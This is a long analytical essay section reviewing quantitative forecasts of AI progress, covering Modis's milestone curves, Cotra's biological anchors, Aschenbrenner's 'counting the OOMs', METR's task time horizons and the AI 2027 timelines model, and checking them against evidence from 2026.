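He fitted curves to the milestones' complexity values in sequence, with each value being the inverse of a gap between milestones. The bell-shaped slope of a logistic curve fitted slightly better than an exponential. To get dates, he inverted the fitted values to turn them back into gaps. The logistic fit gives 0.0223 for the milestone expected in 2033, so the next is due about 45 years later (1/0.0223), in 2078.

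On Modis's exponential, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap between milestones is about 2.1 times shorter than the last. Infinitely many such gaps add up to a finite time. The curve implies a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. Plotted against calendar time, Modis's "exponential" is a hyperbola, and it accelerates in the same way as Korotayev's curve. The two curves reach infinity about seven years apart, although both men started from the same list of milestones.

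The table shows what each curve implies after the Internet. The dates for the hyperbola come from applying Korotayev's formula one gap at a time, which he did not do himself.

| Milestone after 1995 | Modis's exponential | Korotayev's hyperbola | Modis's logistic in 2012 | Modis's logistic in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 2009 | 2012 | 2033 | 2023 (AI, counted as having arrived) |
| Second | 2015 | 2020 | 2078 | 2050–2052 |
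| Third | 2018 | 2024 | 2146 | 2085–2092 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2027 | 2270 | 2142–2163 |

### Did AI arrive on schedule?

In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for the milestone due in 2009 and took this as support for the logistic curve. In a 2020 update, he gave the exponential curve's dates for the first three milestones as 2008, 2015 and 2018, and counted no milestone for any of them. He thought the one expected around 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Modis (2022) still expected the next two milestones in about 2033 and 2078. Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone of 2023, ten years early, and moved the following one to 2050–2052.

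The exponential trend has clearly failed. It predicted five milestones by 2021 and many more soon afterwards, but even by a generous standard, it is hard to find that many events as important as the printing press or the transistor.

The logistic forecast is harder to judge. The old logistic curve predicted a gap of 38 years after the Internet, but AI arrived after 28. In Modis's 2026 list, the gaps since the Renaissance are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The latest gap is shorter again, after two equal gaps in the twentieth century that had looked like the start of a slowdown. By his own measure, the growth of complexity was still accelerating when AI arrived.

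Modis kept the logistic model despite this, and fitted a new curve to a revised list of milestones that begins with the control of fire. The old curve peaked in the mid-1990s, while the new one peaks about three quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, or around 2016. Both peaks fall close to when Modis was writing. The peak has moved with the date of writing, much as Kelly said the singularity does.

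The score also depends on how Modis dates a milestone. He uses the time when society begins to feel its effects, which for AI he takes to be 2023. Korotayev's hyperbola would be exactly right if AI dated from 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The old logistic could still prove right if one dates AI from the arrival of capable household robots and they arrive in 2033.

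The contents of a milestone are just as flexible. In 2012 Modis described a woman who told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. His 2025 list puts social media in the same entry as AI. One of the list's four main sources was a set of 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited.

Modis wrote in 2012 that fading memory alone could explain why milestones seem to crowd together near the present. In 2025 he answered this objection by arguing that people would not forget a handful of supremely important events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onward. Relying on recent milestones reduces the problem of memory, but with only six, the forecast for 2050 depends largely on a few decisions about which events to count and how to date them.

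Modis expects advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing for that date. At least one of these fields will probably produce something important in almost any decade, so the forecast needs a stricter test. He could specify beforehand how large an advance must be to count, and let judges who haven't seen his curve decide whether one qualifies. The judges would need to name the milestones since 1995 at regular intervals, without changing the dates they had already given.

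## Computing power and human yardsticks in AGI essays of the 2020s

Moravec and Kurzweil marked a brain's speed on a log scale of computing and read off the year the trend would reach it. Some forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, still put human benchmarks on a log scale of computing. But their scale shows the total operations used to train one AI system, a number that rises when developers spend more as well as when chips get cheaper. Ajeya Cotra used such a scale in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, as did Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in a 2024 essay.

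### From a brain's speed to a training requirement

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not enough to match the human brain. She expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than evolution's, so she allowed ten times as much, 10^16 FLOP for each second the AI spends thinking.

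Moravec and Kurzweil used a figure like this to estimate the price of a machine that fast. Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to produce the AI. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons, which she called anchors. The simplest is a human lifetime. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. The largest is evolution. She estimated that all nervous systems over roughly a billion years performed about 10^41 FLOP.

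Three other anchors follow the way developers actually train neural networks. A larger network needs more examples to learn from, and experiments suggest roughly how many. Each example also takes time, which Cotra called the horizon length. This is how long the AI has to act before anyone can tell whether it is doing better or worse. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that runs a company might wait years. The requirement is then

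training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

With 10^16 FLOP per second and, for illustration, 10^15 examples, training takes 10^31 FLOP if each example lasts one second, about 4 × 10^34 if it lasts an hour, and about 3 × 10^38 if it lasts a year. This duration, the horizon length, therefore affects the total far more than any dispute about the brain's speed, and Cotra had to guess it.

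| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | computing by one brain up to about age 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | examples lasting seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | examples lasting hours to days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | examples lasting weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
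| Evolution | computing by all nervous systems in our evolutionary past | 10% |
| None of these | every anchor is much too low | 10% |

To get dates, Cotra projected how much training developers could afford. In round numbers close to her central assumptions, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and the budget doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of US economic output. A dollar buys 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and twice as much every two and a half years. Better algorithms halve the computation needed at about the same pace. By 2050 the budget is about $500 billion and a dollar buys 4 × 10^20 FLOP, so the largest run uses 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Algorithms are about 4,000 times as efficient by then, so this run achieves what would have taken nearly 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

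The probability of transformative AI by 2050 is the share of Cotra's weight on requirements below that level. Repeating the calculation for every year gives a curve. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the curve's main points as 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Cotra kept the brain estimate, the falling price of computing and the idea of forecasting a date from when the two meet, but she replaced the line on the chart with a band 17 orders of magnitude wide. Once spending reaches its ceiling in her model, each extra factor of ten delays the date by about four years, so the band translates into decades of uncertainty. She was also more wary of charts than Kurzweil. When releasing the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to spread it by posting only the key graphics,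 partly because it might contain errors.

The spread of dates is only as reliable as the weights, which Cotra set by judgement. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* quotes his main criticism, that the approach was too "ecumenical". Dividing probability among rival hypotheses is a reasonable way to express doubt, but it doesn't help to find out which of them is right.

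### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue that begins in 1988, with Moravec predicting strong AI for about 2010, and ends with Open Philanthropy predicting it for about 2050. (The 2010 date presumably refers to supercomputers, since Moravec did not expect a $10,000 machine until 2020 or 2030.) Yudkowsky thus puts Cotra at the end of a line of forecasters who began with a number from biology and arrived at a date two or three decades away.

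Yudkowsky argues mainly that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating the other. He points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. The computation AGI needs falls as its builders learn more. Yudkowsky adds that Cotra's proposal would require ten trillion times as much computation as earlier estimates based on a single brain. If a forecaster can multiply the biological figure by that much, that figure does little to determine the forecast.

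In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy replies that its method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years. This answers the objection that the predicted date always moves later, but a stable date can still be wrong. Moravec's date stayed at about 2030 for a decade because two large revisions cancelled out.

Cotra's defenders had a better reply, which was that the anchors were meant to bound the date, not to pinpoint it. If training with known methods would be affordable by some year, AGI should arrive by about then, and any new idea would only bring it forward. The dialogue had already considered this argument. In it, Open Philanthropy suggests that if faster methods will predictably come first, its estimate is a soft upper bound and also too late. But it concedes that a distribution centred on 2050 isn't a good upper bound if ignorance of how to build AI adds to the computation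 needed. Yudkowsky saw some merit in the argument, but he maintained that the biological estimate was nearly uninformative about dates.

The list of past failures is weaker evidence than the subtitle suggests, because it contains only a few forecasts and Moravec's 1998 price forecast was fairly accurate. The argument about knowledge is much stronger. Cotra did allow for better algorithms, but assumed they would improve slowly and steadily, and that assumption failed worst.

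By 2022 Cotra had moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040, as she explained in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. In February 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded that a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible and that current estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. It also credited her with predicting the AI boom and with seeing that larger training runs would produce more capable systems. It found that she had been right on most points where her contemporaries had challenged her assumptions.

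### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner's chart covers only 2019 to 2027, while Kurzweil's covered more than a century. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and he then published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* alongside the launch of an investment fund for AGI. The fund gave him a financial stake in the forecast. The essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues that models able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer are "strikingly plausible" by 2027, and that accepting this only requires believing in straight lines on a graph.

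The quantity on the graph is effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the idea with a curve that relates training computation to capability. A better algorithm lets developers reach the same capability with less computation, which shifts the curve to the left. If an algorithm needs only a tenth of the computation, using it has the same effect as multiplying the computation by ten. In symbols,

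effective compute = training FLOP × gain in algorithmic efficiency

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. If training FLOP grow 100-fold (two orders of magnitude, or OOMs) and efficiency grows tenfold (one OOM), effective compute grows 1,000-fold (three OOMs). Aschenbrenner calls this "counting the OOMs". The table gives his count for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, and for the four years after GPT-4.

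| Component | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019–2023 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | from raw model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

Since the two periods have similar totals, he expects another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. His best guess of 5 OOMs is higher than his own trend rates imply. He puts the trend at half an OOM a year for computing and the same for algorithms, which gives 4 OOMs in four years, or a factor of 10,000. The factor of 100,000 in his summary requires training compute to grow by 3 OOMs. He calls that growth "plausible" and considers only 2 OOMs "very likely".

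The inputs also differ in quality. Researchers measured the half-OOM trend in algorithms on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, by finding how much less computation a network needed in 2021 than in 2012 for the same performance. The evidence for language models was much thinner because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for them, with wider error bars. Aschenbrenner also calculated from prices that algorithms supplied roughly half of the growth in effective compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, since GPT-4 cost about as much to use at its release as GPT-3 had at its own. He called this calculation naive. Even the training compute of GPT-4 is an outside estimate, from 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and everything in the right-hand column is a projection.

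Adding the two terms also assumes that an algorithm helps equally at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one change to a network's design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25 FLOP. The efficiency gain then depends partly on the growth in computing, so the two terms are not independent.

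The gains also depend on what researchers hold fixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small networks with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, they come to about 1.6 OOMs in six years, roughly half of Aschenbrenner's rate. The gap could mean that his rate was too high, or that much of the progress appears only in large training runs.

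Unhobbling is Aschenbrenner's word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. These include letting it work through a problem step by step, giving it tools, and training it on people's ratings of its answers. He considered the gains from these changes about as large as the others but left them off his main graph because they are hard to put on the same scale. For example, the gain from training on ratings was measured in model size, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning was measured in effective compute. Human raters preferred a small model trained on ratings to one over 100 times larger without that training, and step-by-step reasoning was worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics problems.

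He did sketch one conversion between the length of a model's output and human working time. He supposes that a person thinks at about 100 words or word fragments a minute, so a few hundred would correspond to a few minutes of human work and several million to months. That range spans 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). An earlier experiment with the board game Hex had found that 1.2 OOMs more computation during play could replace 1 OOM of training. At that rate, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would replace about 3 OOMs of training, close to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Applying the ratio measured in Hex to scientific or office work is a guess.

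Aschenbrenner differs most clearly from Kurzweil in expecting growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs) to slow after the early 2030s, because nobody can multiply spending by a thousand twice and designers can specialise chips for AI only once. He estimates that Moore's law brought 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade at its best and that this decade will bring more than 10. Like Cotra, he treats uncertainty about when AGI will arrive as uncertainty about how much computing it needs. If AGI is equally likely to need any number of OOMs up to 12 above GPT-4, gaining five by 2027 would give it a 42 percent chance of arriving by that year. At the pace of Moore's law, gaining five would take 33 to 50 years. He therefore forecasts AGI soon or possibly much later, and its absence in 2030 would count against his forecast, whereas Kurzweil's endless acceleration allows no such test.

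### Preschoolers and high schoolers

Moravec and Kurzweil used insects, mice and humans as yardsticks, while Aschenbrenner uses stages of school. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. The next mark on his graph is an automated AI researcher or engineer. He calculates that AI has been developing at about three times the pace of a child, which would fit a child taking some 13 years to get from preschool to the end of high school and AI taking four.

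One advantage of Aschenbrenner's labels over Moravec's animals is that they were based on what the models could do. GPT-4, for example, wrote long programs and beat most high school students on their own exams. Moravec estimated a housefly's computing speed from its neurons and then looked for a computer of the same speed, so his label didn't describe any observed ability.

But he chose the lower labels based on what had impressed people at the time. His example of GPT-2's writing is a paragraph about the American Civil War, the best of ten attempts, and he notes that the model could barely count to five. The comparison to a preschooler fits both examples poorly, since preschoolers rarely write about the Civil War and many can count to five. He calls the comparison "difficult and flawed" but still uses it to extend the line.

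The labels also have no fixed relation to the computing axis. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would take 46 days to perform the 4 × 10^21 FLOP of GPT-2's training, nine and a half years for GPT-3's, and between 250 and 1,300 years for GPT-4's. Only GPT-3's figure is close to the age its label implies. GPT-4's training used 8 to 40 times the computation of Cotra's lifetime anchor, yet Aschenbrenner's graph labels the model a high schooler.

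Test scores raise a similar difficulty. Understanding AI gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, of 32.4 percent for GPT-2, 43.9 for GPT-3 and 86.4 for GPT-4, compared with 25 for guessing. Training compute grew by about two orders of magnitude in each step, but the score rose by 12 points in the first step and 43 in the second. Similar increases on the log scale therefore came with very different gains on the test, and no one can say whether log compute or test scores better match a year of school.

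Aschenbrenner answers in a footnote that a suitable measure almost always shows a steady trend: "It's usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph." OpenAI did find such a trend for GPT-4 on programming problems, across six orders of magnitude of computing power, by averaging the logarithm of the success rate. But a researcher who can choose the measure after seeing the data will nearly always find some straight line. The line also doesn't show what score a system would need to do an AI researcher's work. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on that threshold, which he set by judgement.

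### The forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's deadline is a year away and Cotra's median is decades away, but many of their assumptions already have results.

| Forecast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cotra: algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years | far too slow |
| Cotra: even odds of transformative AI by about 2050 | probably much too late |
| Aschenbrenner: 2–3 OOMs more training compute by the end of 2027 | behind, for most Claude models |
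| Aschenbrenner: 1–3 OOMs from algorithms by the end of 2027 | on course or ahead |
| Aschenbrenner: agents in place of chatbots by 2027 | correct |
| Aschenbrenner: AI that can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | partly correct so far |

The best evidence on computing comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on December 4 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually guessed too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the company has confirmed that this total includes training after a model's first pass through its data.

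At half an order of magnitude a year, Aschenbrenner's trend gives 6 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP has 2.5 to 12 times GPT-4's training compute, which is 0.4 to 1.1 orders of magnitude more, compared with 1.9 on the trend. The largest models may have used more. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov says he thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models did, and he uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 for one of them, which is still below the trend.

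Algorithms seem to have made up the difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many tests into one scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 0.8 OOMs. That comes to 2.9 OOMs over the almost four years since GPT-4. Computing adds between 0.4 and 1.1 OOMs, for a total of 3.3 to 4.0. Aschenbrenner's trend gives 3.75, which is about right in total but too high for computing and too low for algorithms.

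That agreement deserves little weight, because estimates of the algorithmic part vary so much. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model will fall 20-fold in the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Applied to the whole period since GPT-4, that annual range would give a gain of between 1 and 9 OOMs. Anthropic hasn't settled the matter either, since it did not disclose which new algorithms it used or how much each contributed, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 points out in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

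Under almost any of these estimates, Cotra's model clearly underestimated how fast the training requirement would fall. A halving every two and a half years would have cut the requirement about fivefold between 2020 and 2026. Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude a year would have cut it 1,000-fold, and a sixfold gain every year nearly 50,000-fold. This supports Yudkowsky's point that the requirement depends on what developers know.

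Kaplan also had evidence against judging a model's ability from its basic training. He compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further by trial and error. A lower loss is better. Faisal (2026) reports the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses score 130, 133 and 140. As Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes, the test settings varied between models, but that is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

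The gains between GPT-4o and o3 came from what Aschenbrenner had called unhobbling. He predicted that a modest amount of trial-and-error training might teach models to check their work, make plans and think for much longer, and this is roughly what happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to such reasoning models. His main graph is less useful as a result, because it shows only the effective compute of base models and leaves out these gains.

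Even pretraining loss has not followed a straight line. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that the logarithmic measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests this happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then put two years of research into one model. If so, a smooth trend would have overestimated progress before the break and underestimated it afterwards. Radar Digital adds that measures of capability did not speed up to match.

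California's law SB 53 also sets a threshold on computing power, using 10^26 training operations to define a frontier model. 自由時報 observes that some very capable models may now fall outside this definition. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, which is within the range of estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4. As algorithms improve, models need less computation to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold loses its meaning, as does a fixed line for brain equivalence.

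Aschenbrenner's prediction about agents came true early. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged in 2021–2025. He also expected models to solve science problems that would take a PhD days. That prediction was too modest, because an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

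His central claim, that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, is harder to assess. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI itself, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments.

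In both accounts, AI plays a large part in the research but does not replace the researcher. Aschenbrenner defined AGI as a system that could fully automate his job or his friends' jobs. Anthropic writes "We are not there yet" about AI that develops its own successor without people.

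## Accelerating curves and milestone lists in AGI writing of the 2020s

Moravec and Kurzweil charted how much computing speed money could buy, while METR charts what AI systems can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) plots each model's release date against the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. With task length on a log scale, the points lie close to a rising straight line. Forecasters disagree about whether that line has begun to bend upward, as Kurzweil thought the computing curve did.

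### How METR fits a time horizon

The researchers used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes three seconds. A much longer one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

To time the tasks, METR had professionals with about five years' experience attempt them, for a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no timings.

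Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and the researchers fit a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is one half, so a model has even odds of success on tasks as long as its horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. Horizons at 80 percent success are four to six times shorter. If the ratio for o3 is five, it succeeds 80 percent of the time on 22-minute tasks and 20 percent of the time on tasks of about nine hours.

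The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the machine works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

Finally, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The horizon grew about 3,300-fold, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The fitted doubling time is 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days.

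Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, and calculates that by mid-2028 AI systems could complete tasks that take an expert several months.

| Source | Tasks and period | Doubling time |
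|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | original tasks, 2019–2025 | 207 days |
| Kwa and colleagues | original tasks, 2024 models only | 143 days |
| Kwa and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, a separate coding test, late 2023–2024 | about 70 days |
| METR | Time Horizon 1.1, whole period | 197 days |
| METR | Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | since 2024 | about three months |

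Fits that start later give faster growth but use fewer models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025. The choice of tasks also affects the result. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old task set and 131 days with the new one.

### Does the line bend?

METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to data on models released up to March 2025, but an exponential fitted much better. It rejected an S-curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing and because small differences in early data greatly change the curve's ceiling. Modis had the same difficulty with world population.

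The test covers only a few models from the faster period. The doubling time could have fallen from about seven months to three or four because the growth rate rose steadily, or because it jumped once around 2024. METR has seven years of data, and Nagy and colleagues couldn't distinguish these possibilities with more than a century of data on information technology.

The chart is least reliable for the newest models, which should provide the deciding evidence. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a model completes nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to one half.

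Equal distances on the time-horizon axis may not stand for equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and finds that the time humans need for a task predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a marked kink between 2 and 30 minutes. If the same gain in ability lengthens the horizon more on one part of the axis than on another, horizons will grow faster there even when underlying progress is steady.

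METR's measure of task length also depends on which people it times. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At one doubling every 207 days, switching between the groups moves every date on the trend by 1.3 to 2.4 years. Kwa and colleagues make the same argument Kurzweil made about the brain. They write that even if their measurements are wrong by a factor of ten, in under a decade agents will complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks.

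The researchers extended the trend line to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, because new employees often become useful after about that long. Their central estimate for reaching that horizon was mid-2029, or 2027 if they used the faster trend of 2024 and 2025. They stressed that most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether the tasks resemble real work. The calculation accounts for neither.

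### Doublings that take 10 percent less time

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming far more capable than people by the end of the year. *AI 2027* was mostly written before METR released its chart, so the scenario's dates did not come from the chart. But its *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, uses METR's trend to estimate when AI will outperform the best human programmers, a stage they call the superhuman coder.

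Lifland and Jurkovic put the doubling time at about 4.5 months and considered three shapes for the future trend. Lifland gave a 45 percent probability to exponential growth, 45 percent to faster growth and 10 percent to slower growth, while Jurkovic gave 50, 40 and 10 percent. In the faster case, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The forecast accounts separately for any further speed-up from AI doing research.

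They argued for the faster case on the grounds that long tasks have much in common. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may require new skills, but a system that can already plan and correct its work over a month may need little more to manage two months. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much less time each doubling should take than the one before.

Suppose the horizon starts at one hour. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. The total for infinitely many doublings is

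4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

| Doublings | Horizon in human working time | Months, if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months, if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 hours, about six months | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | about 520 years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 30 | about 540,000 years | 135 | 43.1 |
| infinitely many | infinite | never | 45 |

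For the first two years, the columns differ by only a few months. In month 45, which is January 2029 counting from April 2025, the constant trend reaches six months of human work, while the faster one becomes infinite. With these central values, choosing the faster trend therefore almost rules out a superhuman coder arriving after 2028.

This assumption is stronger than Kurzweil's double exponential, which stays finite at every date. It belongs with Korotayev's hyperbola, because each doubling takes one tenth of the time left before month 45. The doublings would form a straight diagonal on a milestone plot if we counted back from that month.

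### What titotal objected to, and what the authors changed

In 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that the curve's assumed shape influenced the forecast far more than the evidence did. If the horizon in the example above had started at one second instead of one hour, the constant trend would reach 1,024 hours in month 98 instead of month 45. With shrinking doublings, the same 3,600-fold error in the starting measurement would delay that point by only eleven months, from month 29 to month 40, and the horizon would still reach infinity in month 45.

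The 10 percent reduction in each doubling time matters much more, though nobody had measured it. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, compared with 30 months if each took 15 percent less. Kurzweil's equations depended just as heavily on an unmeasured feedback.

An infinite horizon is less absurd than infinite computing power. If an AI could do any task that a person can, whatever its length, there would be no length at which it failed half the time. Kwa and colleagues accept that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon for this reason. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so anyone who expects such an AI by some date should also expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially before then. This is a good reason to give a faster-than-exponential curve some probability, but it leaves the date open, and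 the change could come as a sudden jump after years of steady doubling.

It also makes the time horizon a poor guide to what happens next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that time horizons can become infinite without other measures of intelligence doing the same, and that growth becomes infinite at a finite date only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks toward zero fast enough. In the example, the 30th doubling takes about six days and the 50th less than one. Developers need time to train and test a model, so progress could follow this path for long only if single releases each brought many doublings.

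*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admitted "important limitations and a few outright errors". Correcting the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder by this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The response still defended publishing a model, arguing that intuition combined with a model beats intuition alone.

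In December, the AI Futures Project published a new version, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its median forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than April's, mainly because the group had improved how it modeled AI speeding up research. METR's estimate of the recent doubling time fell at about the same time, so the forecast moved later even though the trend it had started from became steeper. The model's structure had therefore mattered more than the data. Publishing the model at least allowed outsiders to find the errors. The new version also includes a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes, so readers can try a constant doubling time.

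### Is progress speeding up in 2026?

METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

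The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR said the difference might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that this puts AI several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away.

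That extrapolation requires the speed-up to keep growing. The measurements show a higher rate over about one year, which would also fit a single jump to a new, constant rate. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the first part of the change, in late 2025. The absence of an obvious bottleneck makes a halt less likely, but it doesn't imply that the speed-up will keep growing.

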